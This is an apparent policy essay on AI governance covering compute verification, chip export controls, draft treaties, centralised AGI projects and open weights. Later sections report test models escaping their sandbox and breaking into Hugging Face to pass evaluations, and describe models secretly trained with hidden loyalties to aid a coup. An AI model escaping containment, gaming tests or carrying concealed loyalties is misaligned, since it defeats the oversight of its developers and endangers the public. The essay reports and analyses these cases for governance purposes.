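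Inspectors could make forbidden training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. Text answers are small enough to reach users over the slow link, but conventional training across several such groups would require much larger updates, which the link can't carry efficiently. This approach needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see anyone's code. It would be less effective against low-communication training and reinforcement learning, which can both work over slow links.

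Power meters are available now, but a steady, heavy load could come from climate simulation as well as AI training. Ansari cites software that identified training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators in those tests weren't trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who are.

Whistleblowers would be most useful against large projects. If a secret project employed 200 people and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%, compared with 18% for a project of 20 people. Real employees' decisions to report wouldn't be independent, though, and a government could choose loyal employees and watch them closely. Scher and colleagues propose offering informants and their families asylum and making retaliation against them a treaty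 violation.

Countries could start physical inspections almost immediately if they agreed to them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members request inspections of suspicious sites and require access within 24 hours. However, each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The AI treaty would do better to copy that rule, although a veto would at least alert the other side that something might be wrong.

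The most precise methods are the least ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still classed metering inside chips as needing research. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the metering. Ansari suggests settling for devices that reveal tampering, since a device that no government could break into may be impossible to make.

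Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules at that scale, if research goes well. This supports a treaty that covers frontier developers, but it doesn't show that inspectors could find 160 chips in a warehouse.

### Export controls and smuggling in late 2026

No treaty limits AI chips today. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Congress is now considering tighter limits in the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The government could still approve sales of the older H200 case by case.

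On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The House version includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act on smuggling, and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Members of both parties had recently questioned whether Nvidia's leaders had obeyed existing export law, and this increased support for the package (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

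The same day, American prosecutors announced charges that show how smugglers might evade inspections. They accuse a Chinese electronics executive of diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China on behalf of a company called Megaspeed (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The smugglers allegedly shipped the real servers and then showed American inspectors replicas (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). If the allegation is true, inspectors need to confirm that each server contains the right working chips, not just count the servers.

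The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect when someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. Options include inspections, statements from companies and remote location checks. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

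*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version let the Commerce Department choose among the methods and gave the department up to a year to impose them. It required "periodic" inspections, but Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice so that smugglers can't prepare. Rehman isn't a lawyer, but the alleged use of replica servers supports the argument. An empty server is also less likely to pass a remote check than an inspection, because a working chip must answer the remote check.

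Location checks on exported chips could become the start of an international register. With only an American law requiring these checks, the United States would learn where foreign buyers keep American chips, but China would learn nothing about data centres in the United States. The law also wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself. Both countries would have to disclose their chips before either could rely on the register.

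Export controls have mixed effects on the chances of a treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must cooperate. But the controls encourage China to build a separate supply chain, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to monitor. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

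### What a limit on training would miss

The draft's fixed thresholds would become less effective as training methods improve. Today, the 16 exempt H100s would need about five years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If training methods keep getting three times more efficient each year, then in three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks. The number of hidden chips needed to train a model like GPT-5 in six months would fall from more than 10,000 to about 390.

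Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that produces these improvements, including research on decentralised training. The treaty's technical body could also lower the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues admit that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. The treaty therefore depends on slowing research as well as counting chips. Inspectors could interview many of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, but the paper acknowledges that inspectors would be much less likely to notice a few people working on a new method with ordinary hardware.

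Developers can also get better results by using more computing power when a model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer. Scher and colleagues allow this because, in August 2025, they judged it was not clear that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. Much stronger models have come out since. If models could do a large share of AI research themselves, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for, which is harder to verify and more intrusive than looking for training runs. This is one of the better arguments for acting early, and it means the 2025 draft may already need stricter rules.

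The treaty would leave existing weights in circulation. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using the published ones. They would limit further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP, which would prevent large improvements but not the removal of safeguards. The $4,400 job described earlier, on Zhipu's model, would take roughly 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of the level at which monitoring begins. Sixteen unregistered H100s could do it in about six days.

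Monitoring would also give governments a great deal of power. Inspectors would see developers' code and training data, and officials would track where some researchers worked. Scher and colleagues reply that a private company controlling a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, and that few individuals own more than 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors learn only what they need to know, and that several parties approve any shutdown of chips. These precautions could make monitoring of data centres acceptable, since governments already keep resident inspectors in nuclear power stations. The precautions do less to justify restrictions on research, which would punish people for developing or publishing ideas.

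Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, makes a broader objection in *It's just distributed computing* (2025). He argues that AI is a general use of the world's computers, networks, software and data, so governing AI as a whole would require controlling all of them. He would regulate particular applications instead.

Mueller's objection is too strong for a rule that covers only large clusters, because AI chips have distinctive features, such as large amounts of fast memory, and inspectors could ignore phones and laptops. But the draft treaty goes further. Members would need permission to sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology dates from about 2011, so the restriction would include the processors in most phones. As training became more efficient over time, the treaty might have to cover a growing number of ordinary computers. So Mueller's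 warning is more persuasive about a ban lasting decades than about a few years of monitoring the largest data centres.

### Countries that stay outside

A country that refuses to join could attract developers who want to avoid the limit. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade. Members stopped trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty and restricted imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members could avoid the restrictions by showing that they followed the same rules. Poorer members also received money to help them switch to alternatives, and every UN member state eventually joined.

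Scher and colleagues would use chips in much the same way. Members could normally buy chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. This would put pressure on countries that want data centres but can't make their own chips. China has its own manufacturers and would feel little pressure, so it has to be a founding member. Taiwan also needs special treatment, because China claims it and many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

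*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries whose laws and enforcement meet a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if the supply chain used AI that broke the standard, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. This would give governments a commercial reason to regulate every developer on their territory, and the international body wouldn't have to inspect each company.

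A ban on importing products made with forbidden AI models would be difficult to enforce. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but they can't tell whether a forbidden model helped to design it. Members of the Montreal Protocol faced the same problem when they considered restricting products made with banned chemicals but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them, and they decided that the restriction wasn't feasible. Refusing to sell chips to uncertified countries seems more practical, because customs officers can identify a chip.

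Trade pressure also takes time to work, and some governments will accept the economic losses. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Under the draft AI agreement, a country would have to give a year's notice before leaving and then surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that left because it wanted to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up that equipment voluntarily.

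*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries can deter each other by threatening sabotage. If one country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, rivals could spy on the project, interfere with its training runs, attack its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. No country would have to sign anything, so the threat could apply to governments outside a treaty.

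Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that the analogy with nuclear deterrence holds. A government can recognise a nuclear attack when it happens, but may not know how close a rival is to a dangerous AI system. It also can't be sure that sabotage would delay the rival for long. A developer that loses a data centre may have copies of the weights elsewhere and could resume training on other chips. If a training run is spread over many sites, an attacker has to hit more of them to stop it.

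The threat is also dangerous if either side misjudges the situation. A government that mistakenly believed its rival was about to succeed might bomb a harmless data centre and start a war. Clear thresholds and inspections would make such mistakes less likely. Scher and colleagues include sabotage and military strikes in their draft, but only as a last resort and with reasons given publicly for each action. A country with nuclear weapons might retaliate despite the treaty, so the threat is more credible against weaker countries.

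### Groups that are not governments

Trade restrictions would affect a private group when it tried to buy or rent a large number of chips. A criminal network can't easily make its own chips, and a cloud company could check who was renting them. Certification would work through the country where the group was based, because that country's police could search the group's buildings and arrest people. The country would have a reason to act if its own access to chips depended on doing so, but a weak or corrupt government might fail even if it wanted to help.

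Threats of sabotage work least well against such a group. Another government can't threaten equipment it hasn't located, and people willing to cause a catastrophe may not care about losing their equipment. If intelligence agencies did find a large cluster, they could ask the local police to seize it, which would be far safer than bombing it.

All of these measures work best against groups that need many chips. A group training a frontier model from scratch would need thousands, and would have to deal with suppliers, cloud companies or smugglers who might expose it. But a group that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and retrained it for hacking might need only a few chips for a few days. It could stay below every threshold in the draft treaty, and the authorities would probably learn of it only from an informant, a suspicious cloud provider or the attack itself.

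## Would it be safer to put frontier development under one or a few bodies?

MIRI's draft treaty would halt frontier development everywhere. Other researchers would let it continue, but only inside a single project or a few authorised ones. They hope a developer without competitors could take its time and guard its models properly. But such a project would hold enormous power, and it would be safer only if governments could stop others from building the same systems.

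### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed giving control of nuclear technology to an international body. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), he drew on a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had given President Truman in March.

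An International Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal version, the authority would have owned all the world's uranium and thorium mines and overseen research and production plants, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Countries could have done less dangerous work under licence.

International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. Only the authority could have run uranium plants, so any national plant would have broken the rules, whatever its stated purpose. If countries had run their own plants, inspectors would have had to work out whether each one was secretly supplying a weapons programme. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch still accepted that no safeguards could guarantee that an aggressive country would not make bombs.

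The Baruch Plan failed mainly because of disputes over the veto and over whether controls or disarmament should come first. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. The United States also wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet counterproposal, the Gromyko Plan, would have banned the weapons first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies both plans for lessons about later technologies.

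According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, American officials never considered concessions on the overall proposal. The United States was bringing troops home while Soviet forces remained in Europe, so officials wouldn't give up the bomb without adequate controls. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, and tested its own bomb less than three years later.

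A joint AI project would face a similar problem. The leading country would have to share control before it knew whether the others would keep the agreement, while the others would have to stop competing before they had any real control. The timing is also worse than in 1946, when one country was years ahead. Chinese developers now trail American ones by months and publish their model weights.

### Five designs for AI

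Most current proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the best humans at almost all economically useful mental work. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Members | Voting | Ownership | Security | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational consortium | Any country that signs | Not specified | Member states | An isolated, heavily guarded site | May not train advanced AI |
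| Joint laboratory like CERN | Countries that fund it | One vote per country at CERN | Member states | Would need stricter rules than CERN's | Free to build their own AI |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States, eight allies and later investors | By equity, with 52% for the United States | Countries and private investors | Divided weights and shared kill switches | Benefits if they stop frontier training, otherwise no AI trade |
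| US national project | The United States | The American government decides | The government, perhaps with contractors | Government secrecy and protection | Access on American terms |
| Open Global Investment | Investors from any country | By type of share | Shareholders | Company security under government supervision | Can buy shares or compete |

The strictest proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would forbid anyone outside the consortium from training a model with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's draft. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would withhold chips from countries that did not join. *Taking control* (2023) also combines MAGIC with a worldwide limit on computing power.

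MAGIC would first try to build a provably safe model about as capable as existing ones, and move on to stronger models only if it succeeded. Its staff would work on an isolated network, in separate groups, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Any country could join and share benefits such as new medicines, but only selected researchers would see the most advanced work. Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain how members would vote, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

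CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a gentler model. Its members share the cost of equipment that none of them would buy alone. But its founding convention requires it to publish its results, which would be dangerous for a laboratory making AI models that could help people build weapons. CERN also has no power to stop others from building accelerators. A similar AI laboratory would give smaller countries a share in frontier research, but it would be one more competitor unless existing developers closed.

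*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* goes further and imagines a single AGI under an agency backed by the UN, an engineers' association, governments and companies.

### The Intelsat model

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned the first global system of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, based on its expected use of the system. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members, so the United States had to win some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

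Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that this history proves a joint project can build a strategically important technology. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent within five years and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. The United States later agreed to give up some control, capping its vote at 40%. But European countries had considered a rival system and found that they lacked the technology to build one, whereas China already has the technology to build AI.

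Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI and includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. China could join later but would not be a founder, because the proposal assumes that the United States would refuse to include it. Taiwan would not be a founder either, to make Chinese membership more likely.

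The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning mainly those that don't train frontier models without permission. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as whether to publish weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

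The second condition matters more than it may seem, because companies could buy equity but couldn't vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares didn't count towards the total, the American share of the votes would be

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 68%,

which is more than two-thirds. The United States could then make major decisions alone unless it also needed the agreement of six of the nine founders. The proposal includes that requirement, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

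The founders would also have physical means of restraining one another. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so this arrangement would also need chips that hide the weights from whoever controls the data centre. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

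### A national project and a company that anyone can own

Supporters of a US national project want the government to bring the leading AI companies' researchers and chips together in something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This needs no treaty, so it could start sooner than an international project. But Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that even Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project while he was vice president, and that only a handful of people in Congress did. A secret AI project could have equally little oversight.

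Bostrom would keep AGI in private companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares. He leaves open whether there should be one company or several. The country where a company is based could still regulate it or stop an unsafe product, but would promise not to seize it. Putting some data centres abroad would make that promise harder to break. Foreign investors, including those in rival countries, would have a reason to want the company to succeed, although one country's holdings might be limited to 20%.

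Owning a large part of the company would not necessarily give investors much control. In Bostrom's illustration, each ordinary share has one vote and each share of the most powerful class has 1,000. If 1% of the shares were of the powerful class and the rest were ordinary, the owners of the powerful shares would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the company's founders would have a strong reason to keep the powerful shares.

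### Would one Western project be safer?

A single project should have less reason to cut corners, since fewer teams usually led to safer outcomes in the race model described earlier. A project with a large lead could also pause when it found a problem, and Forethought thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable. Governments would have fewer sites to guard, and inspectors would deal with only one developer.

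These benefits are less certain if China keeps its own projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single Western project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also slow a race and teams inside the project might still compete. Competition can also improve safety, since companies examine one another's models and publish research to look responsible. In 2026, for example, Anthropic tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and reported how easily users could get past its safeguards.

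The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining American chips could increase the American lead, which would leave more time for a pause. But China might combine its own laboratories in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A merged project could also be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it especially hard to pause the project when a pause would be most useful.

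The case for better security is stronger. Suppose that each of five projects has an independent 10% chance per year of losing its weights to thieves. The chance of at least one theft would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A single project would reduce the chance of a theft as long as its risk was below 41%, even if it was a more attractive target. But the thieves might get something more valuable. Forethought expects one project to help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which would have the skill and motive to keep trying. Governments could also provide strong security to several companies without merging them.

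Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, to show that a large organisation can keep secrets. The project kept its secrets from most of the public, but Soviet spies got the design of the bomb, so it is a poor precedent for keeping model weights from a determined government.

Forethought concludes that merging the Western projects could be good or bad, and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. The 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project, partly because other countries could restrain the United States. The distinction is sensible, but it depends heavily on the voting rules and kill switches.

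### How AI could help a small group seize power

People who want to seize power have usually needed many others to help them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to carry out illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They are mainly worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who might use AI to seize power in three ways.

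In the first, AI systems are openly loyal to one leader. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with machines that obey the president even when an order is illegal. Davidson and colleagues recommend requiring government AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough military AI to take over.

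AI can also have secret loyalties. A company's chief executive, or a spy on its staff, could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help them. The model might pass on this loyalty if it helped to train its successors. The recommended defences are independent audits, good records of how developers train their models, and security that stops one person from changing a model unnoticed.

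The third route depends on exclusive access. A few people inside a project might have a much stronger model than anyone else and use it to plan a coup or break into military computers. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power. They also want several independent groups to have access to the strongest capabilities, so that others could notice and resist a plot.

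In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast (also released as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*), Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%. This is his judgement, since there are no past cases to count. But even a much lower chance would be a serious objection to a project that increased the risk.

A single project would make exclusive access easier, because no competitor would have a model of similar strength. It could also make secret loyalties harder to find, since fewer outside experts would be able to recognise them. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to centralise development only if necessary to reduce other dangers, and to add protections against a coup if they do.

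With several projects, more people have an opportunity to attempt a coup. Whether this is safer than having one project depends on whether the other projects could stop an attempt. If rival models are similar in strength, a government or another company could use its own to detect and resist the coup. If one developer gets far ahead, its rivals may be unable to stop it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might be able to disarm other countries and stop them from building their own, though it acknowledges that this is speculative. In that case, an international project with real checks could be safer than a private race that one company wins.

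### Single failures, lost competition and excluded countries

A mistake by a single project could affect everyone. If its method for controlling AI had a hidden flaw, no other laboratory would be using a different method. Customers would also have no other provider if the project shut down or withdrew their access, as Anthropic had to do under the American order in June 2026.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own research. This would make it less likely that one bad idea dominates, but every extra laboratory would need the same protection against theft. Having several laboratories also wouldn't help much if the same officials decided which research to fund and which results to release.

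Competition gives companies a reason to sell better AI more cheaply and to more people, because they would otherwise lose customers to rivals. A project without rivals could keep its best models to itself and still survive. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but warns that the project could later cancel this arrangement.

Most people would have little say in a project run by a few rich countries. The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's population but would hold 67% of the equity. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get roughly 1%, which is about the minimum investment for a seat on the board. Its stake would come from the equity set aside for countries in good standing, half of which depends on population. Forethought calls the choice of founders unjust to most people, but thinks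 it may be the only feasible way to limit American control.

Bostrom points out that an American national project would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares it with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 for an American project, even if all Americans had an equal stake, and is about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. Taxes on AI companies would spread the benefits further.

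Both figures show extreme inequality, and the calculation doesn't settle who would have more control. A poor American would have a vote in an American project but might not be able to afford shares. Someone in Kenya with no savings would have no direct influence in either case, unless a government or charity bought shares for them. Bostrom's fallback argument is that companies and stock markets already exist, while a more representative organisation might take decades to create. He also doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets.

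### Stopping everyone else

All the benefits of having only one project depend on preventing frontier development outside it. MAGIC would ban outside training above its limit. Intelsat for AGI would rely on members' promises, payments to countries that refrain from frontier development, and trade restrictions on those that don't. A US national project could refuse to sell chips to its rivals. Under the single-company version of Open Global Investment, governments would also hinder the company's competitors, and the company could buy some of them. A joint laboratory like CERN would have no way to stop outside development.

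MAGIC's limit on training would stop Moonshot from training models the size of Kimi K2.5, but Intelsat for AGI would require permission only above 10²⁷ FLOP, about 170 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Developers could go on training and publishing models much stronger than Kimi K2.5. Like other fixed thresholds, this limit would weaken as training methods improved. The project could lower it, but outsiders who had bought chips under the old limit would have good reason to object.

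If open-weight developers stayed outside a centralised project, the time it had for a pause would depend on how far behind they were. If they trailed by four months, a six-month pause to fix a safety problem would leave the project two months behind. It would therefore have to choose between losing its lead and releasing a system it didn't trust.

Forethought would increase the lead by funding training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Past frontier runs grew about fivefold a year while methods improved about threefold, which together is a factor of 15. At that rate, a threefold increase in computing power is worth

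log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.41 years,

or about five months, and a tenfold increase about ten. Added to the original four months, this would give the project a lead of 9 to 14 months. It could afford a six-month pause, but probably not several. The larger runs would also bring dangerous abilities forward, a cost that Forethought accepts in exchange for more control.

Outsiders might fall further behind if the project kept its methods secret. Followers now learn from published papers and from the answers of leading models, and a consortium that published nothing and sold no access would cut off both. But countries that gave up their own AI would want something in return. Intelsat for AGI would sell them limited access to its models, and someone could use that access to train another model on the answers (distillation). MAGIC could share a new drug without giving anyone access to the model that designed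 it. Sharing only the products is safer, but less attractive to a country that wants to build its own AI industry.

Even a secretive project would only delay an open-weight model that could help make a biological weapon. The delay would be valuable if the project used the time to develop vaccines and other defences. Governments could prevent such a model only with a limit on training that covered China as well as the project's members. If they could enforce that limit, they could exempt three or four closely inspected companies from it instead of one. This would be somewhat less secure and leave some racing, but it would avoid a monopoly.

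### What happened in 2026

By early December 2026, no government or leading laboratory had publicly adopted a project with exclusive rights to frontier AI. The closest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which seven European countries launched in Paris on 2 December. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit that combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027.

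EFAI is meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI, and *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), from the French president's office, calls this "sovereign" research. It doesn't stop anyone else from building frontier models, so if it succeeds it will add one more competitor. Its private funding of about €160 million a year would not pay for many attempts at a leading model. Still, European governments could gain experience of running a laboratory together. They might also gain some bargaining power, since Forethought suggests that America's allies could threaten to build their own AGI if the United States refused to share control.

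The United States has a large national programme, the Genesis Mission, but it uses AI for scientific research and doesn't replace the companies that build AI. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects. In October, companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put $2.4 billion of tools and computing credits into the programme's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The companies are cooperating on research but still compete at the frontier.

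The leading American companies are also planning a shared regulator. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, which came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates itself. The White House has since created a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an agreement with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence may let the industry set up such a body for safety and security standards.

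This plan could lead to a small group of authorised developers. American stockbrokers generally can't do business with the public unless they join their industry's regulator, and Congress could make a similar rule for frontier AI. Established companies would then help decide who could compete with them, so the government would need to check that safety rules weren't just keeping out newcomers. Moonshot and Zhipu could keep publishing model weights from China without joining.

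## Can safety be achieved while development stays decentralised?

Supporters of decentralised development would rather prepare society for capable AI than limit who can build it. They expect strong models to spread whatever governments do, and think open-weight models can help companies and public agencies defend themselves. Many cite an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

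OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models found a flaw in their isolated test environment, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass the tests.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which let the attacker run code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected login credentials and moved through several clusters of servers over a weekend. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform.

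Hugging Face noticed the break-in with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial American models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

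The staff switched to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because they ran the model on their own servers, they also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. The version they used was a product of decentralised development, since Nvidia had compressed the Chinese model to make it faster, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

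The incident shows that a defender may urgently need a capable model and that a provider's safety filters can hinder the defence. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose, before an attack happens, a model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

One case can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. That comparison would also have to count attacks like the ones on South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. The incident also doesn't prove that the weights had to be public, because Anthropic could have given verified investigators a less restricted version of its models. Some companies offer such access to people who study defence, but Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

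Hugging Face also had AI engineers and suitable chips. A small hospital has neither and would need someone else to run GLM-5.2. The attackers were closed models, so the incident also shows that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee control.

### The industry letter and its signatories

The launch of Kimi K3 and the subsequent fear of an American ban prompted the industry to defend open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, as Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development*.

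The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accepted that nobody can control published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But they said that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can examine. They asked the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

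Most of the best-known signatories would profit from this. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Meta and Mistral publish weights, and DoorDash uses many Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, are partial exceptions, but the letter didn't commit them to publishing anything. Anthropic, which didn't sign, could lose sales to cheaper open models.

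Some people behind the signatories also worry about concentrated power. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face had made this his main point at the UN Security Council. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of Databricks, another signatory, questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Stoica told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. A limit that China also accepted would weaken his argument about malicious users, but it would not reduce the worry about concentrated power.

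### What people gain from open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes several benefits of open models. Researchers can study how a model works internally and can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Hospitals and banks can process confidential records on their own machines. Developers can adapt a model to a language its maker neglected, or change which behaviour counts as acceptable. The experiments on tamper-resistant safeguards described earlier also depended on access to weights.

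Local copies also matter for sovereignty, as the sudden loss of Fable in June showed. They can also keep working if the internet fails, which Brookings considers important for equipment such as search-and-rescue drones.

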